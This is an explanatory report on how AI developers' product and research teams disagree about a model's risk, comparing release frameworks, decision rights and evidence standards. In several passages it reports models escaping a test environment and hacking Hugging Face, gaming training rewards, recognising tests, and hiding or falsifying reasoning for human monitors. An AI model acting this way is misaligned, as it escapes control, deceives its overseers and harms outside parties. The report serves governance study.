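# Resolving disagreements between product and research teams over a model's assessed risk

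## Why product and research teams judge the same model differently

Companies that develop advanced AI models try to judge how dangerous a new model is before they let customers use it. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from a model are, given its capabilities and the protections around it. Research and product teams both play a large part in this assessment. The research team, which here includes safety, evaluation and alignment staff, tests and studies the model's capabilities, behaviour and protections. Alignment staff try to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. The product team builds, schedules and sells the service through which the public uses the model, and is responsible for the service's use and revenue. The two teams can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release.

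These disagreements became far more public in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The New York Times reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met to discuss what to do, and that many of them agreed companies were building AI too fast. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

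### From a trained model to a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers first measure what a model can do and compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, that call for stronger safeguards. Safeguards make harm less likely or less severe, and include training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output, monitoring its users and restricting who gets access. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. For example, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,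 2026).

Testers run automated tests first. If more evidence seems necessary, experts run slower studies, such as laboratory trials, to check whether the automated results were right. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.

Staff then assess the safeguards. They list the ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and report how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains, known as the residual risk. Both sets of findings go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

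Other developers follow a similar order. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report, which sets out the company's evidence, reasoning and conclusion on the risk of its models. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. These reports appear every three to six months, while individual releases come with a system card, the public document on a model's tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) also ends its assessments with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

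In 2026, part of this review began to take place earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, was quoted on the reason in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He said a smart model with the wrong aims can do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from sealed research environments to employee use, and another before public release. The company had paused some training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra. Product and research staff can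 therefore disagree about a model's risk at several stages, from training to public release.

### What each team sees

Product staff know who wants the model and for what. They hear from customers whose harmless requests the model refused, watch what rivals offer, and know what each week of delay costs. Their employer judges them by launches, usage and revenue. Research staff see the failures firsthand, such as a filter that a colleague bypassed in an afternoon or a model that cheated on its test. They earn their standing by finding problems. Both views are true but partial, and people tend to give most weight to the evidence they handle every day.

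The product side usually has the money. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Former Meta employees told CNBC in 2025 that the company's product group had been taking computing power and staff from FAIR, its long-standing research unit. Meta replied that its commitment to FAIR remained strong.

Where risk assessors sit in a company also affects what they see. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its central team for catastrophic risks and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives the case for each arrangement. A central team can see all the risks together and be named as responsible for a warning, but warnings sent to it can go unheeded. Assessors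 inside the teams that build the models are closer to the engineering but also to the launch schedule.

### Four kinds of disagreement

"This model is too risky" can mean at least four things, and how to settle the argument depends on which one the speaker means.

Some disagreements are about facts, such as how often a filter fails to stop a request for help with a cyberattack. If attackers make 100,000 such requests a month, a filter that misses one in 10,000 lets ten through, while one that misses one in 500 lets 200 through. Testing can settle which rate is closer, but it takes many attempts. If a tester makes 300 attempts and none gets past the filter, the result shows, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only that the filter fails less often than about once in 100. Supporting a figure of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, and the attempts would have to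 resemble those of real attackers.

Teams can disagree about whether a test captures a model's risk, and running the same test again will not settle the matter. OpenAI treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound, because users later find better ways to draw ability out of a model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. People also disagree about how to design a test. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, believed that a hard cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One AI company dismissed this and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. Resolving such disagreements requires a different kind of evidence, such as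 an outside expert's judgement or a trial closer to real use, and agreement on what the test must show.

People who accept every number may still disagree about how much risk is too much. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it puts no number on "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which follows European and Californian rules, sets a much lower bar for systemic risk, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Two colleagues could each cite a company document and mean harms of very different sizes. No experiment can determine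 which level is right, so someone with the authority has to choose one, preferably before the results are in.

The last kind of disagreement is over how to weigh harm against benefit. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model, and argued that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. A product manager and a researcher might agree on how much Astra would help each side and still weigh the two differently. A threshold is a limit that no amount of benefit can raise, but in this kind of disagreement the benefit counts, and someone responsible for both the harm and the benefit has to weigh them. Changing the options, for example by giving defenders access first, sometimes helps.

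Outsiders often cannot tell why two organizations judge risk differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026, days after Anthropic had said that the safeguards in its own 186-page report made a pause unnecessary. The public statements do not show whether Anthropic had better safeguards or tolerated more risk. The contrast was also smaller than it looked. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had itself paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks.

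### Pressures that cause disagreement or hide it

Rivals largely determine how fast a company releases its models. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. That November, rumours of the project led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to order a chatbot as quickly as possible, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

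Testing time has shrunk. Testers had six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days for its later model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The figures come from a Financial Times investigation, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that eight people described the shorter tests for it. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they too now got days instead of weeks. A worrying result is hardest to act on when it arrives two days before a launch, because the company has already promised customers the date.

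The teams also disagree because the cost of a safety measure can be estimated more precisely than the harm it avoids. Constantin puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* expects longer waits for customers. Suppose a delay costs $20 million for certain and would prevent a possible $10 billion accident. If the chance of the accident is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the delay looks wasteful. If the chance is one in 200, the expected loss is $50 million and the delay looks worthwhile. The decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and the company pays for the delay while outsiders would bear much of the harm from an accident.

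Silence in a release meeting is poor evidence of agreement, because other pressures also keep people quiet. Outside evaluators can test unreleased models only if companies let them, so, in Chan's words, "you have to stay on their good side". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told the New York Times that people had long been too afraid of seeming alarmist to speak publicly.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the Hugging Face attack on a company culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). These are allegations, and a rushed schedule does not by itself show that the people who set it misjudged the risk.

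### What the product side gets right

Excess caution also harms people, although they are harder to identify. If a software maintainer gets a capable model three months late, flaws stay open three months longer. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have argued that broad access is safer because it lets more of society build defences, much as road design and seat belts made cars fit for general use. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead on AI, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting the best American models would undercut the country's strategy in the AI race. Anthropic argues on safety grounds that if one careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. All of these arguments serve the interests of the people making them, so they need checking, but self-interest alone is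 no reason to dismiss them.

Researchers can also misjudge risk. Tests on a model that no longer refuses requests are designed to show something near the worst case, so anyone who reads the results as a forecast of what customers will do overstates the danger. Researchers can also have an incentive to raise alarms. They will be blamed for years if they miss a disaster, but if they warn of a harm that never comes, they can always credit the safeguards. It is hard to say how often this distorts assessments, and there is little public evidence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that some Anthropic investors wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down the talk of doom, but investors are hardly neutral judges of whether such talk is exaggerated.

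### The disputes of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, is the fullest public account of such a conflict. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article reports that the models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to control in internal tests. It says some had learned to game the rewards used in training, and the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the human monitors.

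Staff were debating whether to stop releasing such models to the public and keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. One option was to sell access through narrower products for business, science and mathematics. According to Business Today, researchers warned that internal testing and use also carry risks. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

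An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply directly addresses the charge about profit, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report includes no response to that charge from executives. Because the employees are anonymous and Mills does not say what share of staff they speak for, the account is good evidence that the dispute exists but not of its size. Some researchers have said similar things under their own names, and some safety staff resigned or were dismissed in the autumn.

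The split that Mills describes only partly matches the division between research and product teams. Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others, who know the same models, want training to stop. These people do the same kind of work but disagree, largely over the factual question of whether a technical solution will come in time. Individuals can also be hard to place on one side. Pachocki, who argued with Altman for broad access, has also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman, who has a business to run, called that proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

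## Deciding in advance who assesses, who advises and who decides

For product and research teams to argue usefully, their company has to settle beforehand who writes the risk assessment, who comments on it and who makes the final decision. The recognised authority to make, block or reverse a particular decision is called a decision right. Companies find it easier to assign these rights before anyone has seen the test results. Afterwards, everybody can work out which arrangement favours their own view, and the teams end up arguing about who should decide instead of about the model.

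Staff also need to know who holds each role. In Obsolete's 2025 article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a former OpenAI employee said safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. This is one person's memory, but someone in that position would have struggled to tell whether a colleague was overstepping.

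### OpenAI: an advisory group and one decider

OpenAI adopted the current version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It was still applying that version in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The promised rewrite of the framework may change who assesses, who advises and who decides.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the test results in a Capabilities Report and the assessment of the safeguards in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI's framework does not specify who writes either report. The first version, a beta, was clearer because it assigned the technical work and the regular reports to a Preparedness team. The 2025 version does not mention such a team.

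OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, in unclear cases, whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. It only makes recommendations about release. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". A board committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

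This division is sensible because people who understand the tests judge what the model can do, and an executive who answers for both the harm and the benefit judges whether the risk is acceptable. But the boundary between the two roles is unclear. A High finding obliges the company to have adequate safeguards before release, so the SAG's finding ought to bind leadership. Yet leadership makes "all final decisions", and the framework doesn't specify whether those include overruling the SAG on whether a model crossed a threshold.

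The SAG's independence is weaker than its duties suggest. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them, so a member who keeps advising against launches needs the people who wanted to launch to renew their seat. The short terms are meant to bring in fresh views, and nothing in the rule shows that anyone has lost a seat for unwelcome advice. OpenAI also asks the SAG to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Advisers who follow that instruction have already allowed for disruption to the product before the chief executive reads their advice, and the chief executive may then allow for it again.

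Newer reviews may not always reach the SAG. In its November 2026 account of the checks between research, internal use and public release, OpenAI wrote that staff "may" review their determinations with the SAG, under the board committee's oversight. Under the framework, by contrast, the SAG reviews the reports for every covered deployment.

OpenAI has also given one decision to staff much lower in the organization. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model appears to have broken a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An unresolved disagreement therefore leads to a pause. The rule suits a training run because staff can restart it the same afternoon.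 It would be harder to apply to a launch that customers are waiting for, although a company could still decide in advance that an unanswered objection postpones the launch.

### Anthropic: two signatures and a special case

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together after receiving the risk report, colleagues' criticisms and any comments from outside experts. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that helps oversee the company, along with their decision and the internal feedback. Directors and trustees can therefore read the objections, but only after the decision, and Anthropic's policy does not expressly allow either body to reverse it. The board still has its ordinary authority over the chief executive, but using it over a single release would be a more drastic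 step.

The company may argue from marginal risk, saying that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. The extra approval makes sense because any developer can make this argument, and a company in a hurry will find it attractive whether or not it is true.

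The policy has no separate procedure for judging whether the argument played a major role, and it makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls about interpretation. The RSO, one of the two people whose authority the rule limits, can therefore decide whether the rule applies. The board and trustees could object when they receive the report, and so could employees, since Anthropic shows the unredacted version to at least 200 of them.

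OpenAI treats the same argument differently. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, the company announces it, and its own protections remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit what leadership may decide without adding another approver. The two approaches would work well together, since the conditions would give an outside approver specific requirements to check.

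Anthropic requires two signatures but sets out no way to resolve a disagreement between the signatories. On the plain reading, either one can block a report by refusing to approve it. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss one. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can refuse a chief executive more safely than a middle manager can, but a chief science officer also has a stake in the research going ahead.

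Risk reports appear months apart, so a dispute over a launch will often fall between two of them. The RSO matters most then, because the role includes approving relevant development and deployment decisions. The next report must also discuss whether certain earlier decisions to deploy models inside the company still seem reasonable.

Rules do little to restrain a decider who can rewrite them in the week of a launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive and RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes and leadership decides, as it does with releases. Rules in this field change often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February and May, and a fifth followed in July. One of these versions strengthened outside control by allowing the LTBT to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

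### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other three large developers publish less about who assesses, who advises and who decides. Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its February 2025 framework required a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold, and named several internal councils that might approve the plan, including its AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind reports that later versions added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable and, in April 2026, another set of capability levels to track. A committee is harder to pressure than one person, but it is also harder to hold to account because each member can blame the others.

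Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the assessment and a written recommendation, which must argue that the benefits outweigh the residual risk. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the relevant research or product teams review the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more information or requires more safeguards. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic texts, Meta's framework gives product staff a formal place in the review. This is an advantage because product staff who must put their view in writing cannot confine it to a private conversation with the chief executive.

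| Company and date of rules | Who drafts | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse | Who appoints the advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not named | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Leadership |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Colleagues, usually also outside experts | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | No express power | No standing advisory group |
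| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not named | No separate adviser named | Internal councils | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff assessing the model | The same staff, by written recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not stated; the board oversees | Not stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not named | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |

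The rules are least detailed in the last two columns. Few people would notice the gap in a launch nobody disputes, but in a dispute the losing side will want to know who could overturn the decision and whether the advisers were free to give their real opinion.

### Adviser or veto-holder

The simplest argument for keeping safety reviewers as advisers is that whoever decides on a launch has to weigh harm against benefit, and a reviewer responsible only for preventing harm has little reason to count the benefit. Advisers may also be more candid. If the word "unsafe" automatically stops a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the reviewer who has to write it comes under pressure, as does whoever chooses the reviewer. An adviser can report an uncomfortable estimate and leave the launch decision to others.

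However, a decider can easily ignore advice that nobody else sees, and an adviser who keeps losing arguments may stop preparing properly for them. A veto at least forces the side that wants to launch to produce evidence or change the plan.

A company can use different arrangements for different questions. A veto works best when the question is factual and the company has already agreed on the test, such as whether a filter meets its required failure rate. If the research team finds that it does not, the product team's wish to launch is irrelevant. An advisory role suits questions about weighing harm against benefit, because expertise in testing does not make someone more likely to be right about them. As a middle course, reviewers can stop a release until the board has met and either upheld the stop or lifted it in writing. This delays the launch by some days, and anyone who overrides the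 warning has to sign the decision.

### One signature or two

A single decider is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible if the decision is wrong. The reason to have two is that one may catch the other's mistakes, and simple arithmetic shows when it is reasonable to expect this.

Suppose one decider wrongly approves an unsafe model one time in ten and wrongly holds back a safe one equally often. If a release needs two signatures and the two people err independently, the company releases an unsafe model only when both are wrong, which happens one time in 100 (0.1 × 0.1). Both approve a safe model 81 times in 100 (0.9 × 0.9), so the company holds back 19 safe models in 100 instead of ten.

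Among 100 models, five of them unsafe, the second signature prevents an average of 0.45 unsafe releases and causes 8.55 needless delays, or 19 delays for each unsafe release avoided. If a delay costs $20 million, the second signature pays for itself when an unsafe release does more than about $380 million of harm on average. That is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars at which OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts.

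These error rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the two people err independently. If each approves an unsafe model with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, both approve it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and a correlation of one half, that is 5.5 in 100, so the second signature removes less than half of the mistakes, and with perfect correlation it removes none. Two executives who read the same summary, own the same shares and sat through the same planning meeting will probably make many of the same errors. Two signatories can even do worse than one if each reads less carefully because the other is also reading.

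The second signatory should have separate sources of information and a different line of promotion. It would help if this person spoke to the testers directly and wrote down a judgement before hearing the chief executive's.

OpenAI allows the chief executive to designate someone else to accept the residual risk, and its framework does not exclude the head of the product being launched. Companies should name the delegate before the assessment results arrive and rule out anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

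### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large firms have long divided such duties using a standard model called the three lines of defence. The people who run a risky activity, such as a bank's trading desk, are responsible for its risk and must control it day to day. A separate group, such as the bank's risk department, sets limits, advises them and checks that they stay within those limits. Internal auditors, who report to the board, examine the work of both. The Institute of Internal Auditors set the model out in a 2013 paper and revised it in 2020.

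The collapse of Barings bank in 1995 shows why the duties need separating. Nick Leeson ran both the trading in Barings' Singapore office and the back office that settled and recorded the trades, which let him hide losses of more than £800 million. An AI company needs the separation even if everyone is honest, because people who build something tend to check for the failures they have already thought of.

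In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines of defense model, partly to find risks that nobody is covering and partly to give the board better information. He treats both research and product development as activities that create risk. On that view, the product team and the researchers who train the AI model are both risk owners, even when they disagree, and someone else has to do the checking.

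This division of roles fits an AI laboratory awkwardly because the research team, as usually defined in this subject, does several of the jobs. An evaluator who measures whether a model can plan a cyberattack is checking somebody else's work. An alignment researcher who trains the same model to refuse such requests is building a safeguard, and is checking their own work if they then report how reliably it refuses. Calling both of them "safety staff" hides this difference. The product team may also be right to distrust a favourable assessment of the safeguards from the people who spent six months working on them, just as the evaluators may be right to distrust the launch plan.

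Dividing the duties by task would work better than dividing them by department. The person who built a filter should supply the evidence and explain it, while somebody else designs the decisive test and writes the finding. The two could swap roles for the next model. This arrangement is hard to staff because few people know how to draw out a new model's full ability, and the best of them are often busy training it. An outsider to the project also needs computing power, full access and several weeks to learn the model's peculiarities. If only a few days are available, a well-informed colleague with a conflict of interest may find more than an independent one who has just arrived.

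The auditors' role is the least developed. An auditor can confirm that the SAG received a report before the launch, but would need unusual expertise to judge whether the tests in it were good. Anthropic plans roughly yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but expressly excludes the substance of its decisions from those reviews.

Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which reported in 2013 on the failures behind the financial crisis and later scandals, concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and compliance officers lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. A company can define the right roles and still leave the person in one of them without influence by paying them too little or consulting them too late.

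### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, turns a version of this model into rules. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but Meta declined. METR's (2025) template for a company framework under the Code includes a separate section on risk responsibility.

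The Code separates four duties. Oversight means supervising the whole process, and is the job of a board committee or another suitable independent body. Ownership means managing the risks, and is the job of the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the heads of research or product. Support and monitoring includes carrying out the risk assessments. Assurance means checking on the board's behalf that the arrangements work, for example through internal audit. The Code also requires companies to give the people with these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power.

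The most important rule for disputes concerns monitoring. The Code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, it assigns monitoring to at least one senior executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. A company may divide the work differently if it can show that the result suits its structure. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as RSO was already hard to reconcile with this standard.

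OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the Code, deals mainly with legal responsibility. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, and its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for deployment decisions. The public summary does not identify an executive who monitors risk without also running research or product work, though a fuller internal version might.

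### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

OpenAI faced these questions in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research teams and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, announced plans to leave. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

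The disputed Financial Times report about Preparedness, OpenAI's central team for catastrophic risks, followed in August. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian account of that report, says the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February and would now work on AI systems that improve themselves. The article counts the team as another dissolved safety group, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

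In its denial, OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for the first version of its story and wrote that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now answer for separate areas of risk.

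Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a team. "Disbanded" is too strong if the same specialists do the same work under the same head of safety, but "not disbanded" leaves out a lot if they now take their priorities from different managers and nobody leads them as a group. The public accounts do not show how far either description applies. The change also cannot be called a breach of the Preparedness Framework, because the 2025 version never promised a Preparedness team.

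### Whether safety staff belong inside research

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the merger in a memo quoted by WIRED. He said that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told the magazine that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The argument for having assessors work beside the engineers is serious. A colleague who helps plan a training run can change it, whereas a separate team that first sees the model two weeks before launch can only ask for a delay or a patch. Harm can now also occur during internal testing, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, so a reviewer who waits for a finished product may be too late to prevent it. Assessors who work beside the engineers also pick up informal knowledge, such as which tests the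 engineers privately distrust.

A leader with authority over both groups can also stop work directly. After the attack, Glaese said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until these met the new requirements, "as long as it takes". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A safety chief outside research might have had to negotiate for that. This is decent evidence that an integrated structure can stop work, but it followed a public disaster that had embarrassed the whole company. Stopping work would be harder if the warning were unknown outside the company and the model had not yet done anything wrong.

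The main argument against the merger is that a manager responsible for research output can hear and settle a disagreement between an evaluator and a model builder before the SAG, the product team or the chief executive knows about it. Jain's staff report through Glaese, who reports to Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter article by aidatumpoint, focuses its criticism on this reporting line more than on the number of safety leaders who have left. The research organisation may then present a single agreed view, and product staff who accept it will believe it is the safety staff's assessment when it is a compromise between safety and the training schedule. Under the Code's benchmark, the head of both research and safety would also be the wrong person to monitor risk, although OpenAI may have given that duty to somebody else.

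A second objection is that dividing the work by subject can leave gaps between subjects. For example, OpenAI notes in its own framework that a model able to get past the company's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk. The biology lead might rely on a monitoring system that the cyber lead knows can be broken, so someone has to put the two facts together. OpenAI can answer that Jain oversees all three areas and that the SAG sees the reports. That is a fair answer if Jain and the SAG have enough time and detail, but a manager with a large department and a vacancy to fill may not.

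A company should probably embed most of the staff but keep the final assessment separate. The people who run tests and build safeguards gain more from closeness than they lose. The few who write the conclusion on residual risk should have their own access to the raw results and a manager outside research and product who sets their pay. They should also be able to send their conclusion unedited to the chief executive and the board committee. A group of five or six could do this even in a company that trains many models. The group would sometimes be slow or wrong, and its members would need regular time inside the technical teams to stay competent.

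Such a group also needs to keep working when its leader leaves. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading the SAG in 2025 according to Obsolete, left OpenAI in July 2026. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish who sits on the SAG or who chairs it. OpenAI also lists a Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to its governance rules, but it named no successor in that post in its August statement about Scandinaro's old team. A company can easily prevent this uncertainty by naming a deputy for each role and telling staff on the day the holder changes.

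## Agreeing on the standard of evidence before the results arrive

People can know who makes the decision and still disagree about what the evidence has to show. Test results on AI models are often unclear, but the company has to decide in someone's favour anyway. The side with the burden of proof, meaning the duty to prove its case, loses when the evidence is weak. A criminal court acquits if the evidence of guilt is weak, while a drug regulator refuses to approve a medicine if the evidence that it works is equally weak.

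A company can release a new model unless testers show that it is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the research team. Or it can hold the model back unless testers rule the danger out, which puts the burden on whoever wants the launch, usually the product team. If the company hasn't chosen between these rules before the results arrive, the two teams will argue about the choice afterward, often while believing that they are arguing about the results.

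### One result, two decisions

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model helps untrained people do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. It gives 40 novices a harmless stand-in task. Twenty use the model and 20 have only the internet. The company has agreed that an improvement of 25 percentage points or more would be dangerous. Nine people finish the task with the model and five without it.

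The measured improvement is 20 points (45% against 25%), but with so few people, the usual 95% range runs from about −9 to 49 points. The model might slightly hinder novices, or it might help them nearly twice as much as the company considers dangerous. Neither team can prove its case from these results. The company could therefore justify releasing the model if the research team has to show that the improvement is at least 25 points, or holding it back if the product team has to show that it is less.

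The choice of rule also affects who wants a good test. If research has to prove danger, a product manager gains from a small, quick trial, because a small trial rarely proves anything. If product has to rule danger out, a small trial blocks the launch, so the product manager has a reason to pay for a large one. For example, if the true improvement is ten points, the company would need about 145 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of ruling out an improvement of 25 points. Since the product side usually has more money, its incentive to fund a large trial is a good practical argument for giving it the burden of proof.

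A research team can also abuse the stricter rule. Nobody can rule out every danger, so a team that never defines "ruled out" can hold a model back forever. The rule is fair only if the company states what level of danger must be ruled out, and with how much confidence. A company that can't rule out the danger can still release the model with the safeguards it would use if the danger were real. A false alarm then results in some wrongly refused requests and extra computing. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models this way in 2025.

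OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is clear about the burden of proof for safeguards: the Safety Advisory Group must be confident in them before it recommends releasing a High model. The framework is less clear about whether a model's capabilities count as High. That depends on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the framework does not specify which way to lean when the evidence is balanced. A dispute over this classification matters a great deal because a High finding moves the burden onto the people who want to launch.

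### What to write down before testing

Product and research leads can avoid much of this by agreeing on six things before anyone runs the tests. The table shows each one for the laboratory trial.

| What to write | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm in question | Someone with basic training makes a known pathogen with the model's help |
| The threshold | Novices finish the stand-in task at least 25 percentage points more often with the model |
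| The tests that count | One trial with 145 people in each group, using a version of the model that does not refuse; automated quizzes only help to decide whether to run it |
| The result that would change each side's mind | Research drops its objection if the whole 95% range is below 25 points; product accepts a delay if the whole range is above 25 |
| The default if the evidence is inconclusive | Release only with the stronger biology filters |
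| The time reserved for follow-up | Four weeks, already in the launch schedule |

The result that would change each side's mind is the hardest of these to write. If a researcher can't name any result that would be reassuring, they probably object to something other than the danger under test, and a product manager who can't name one that would justify a delay regards the test as a formality. It is much better to learn either of these a month before launch than on launch day.

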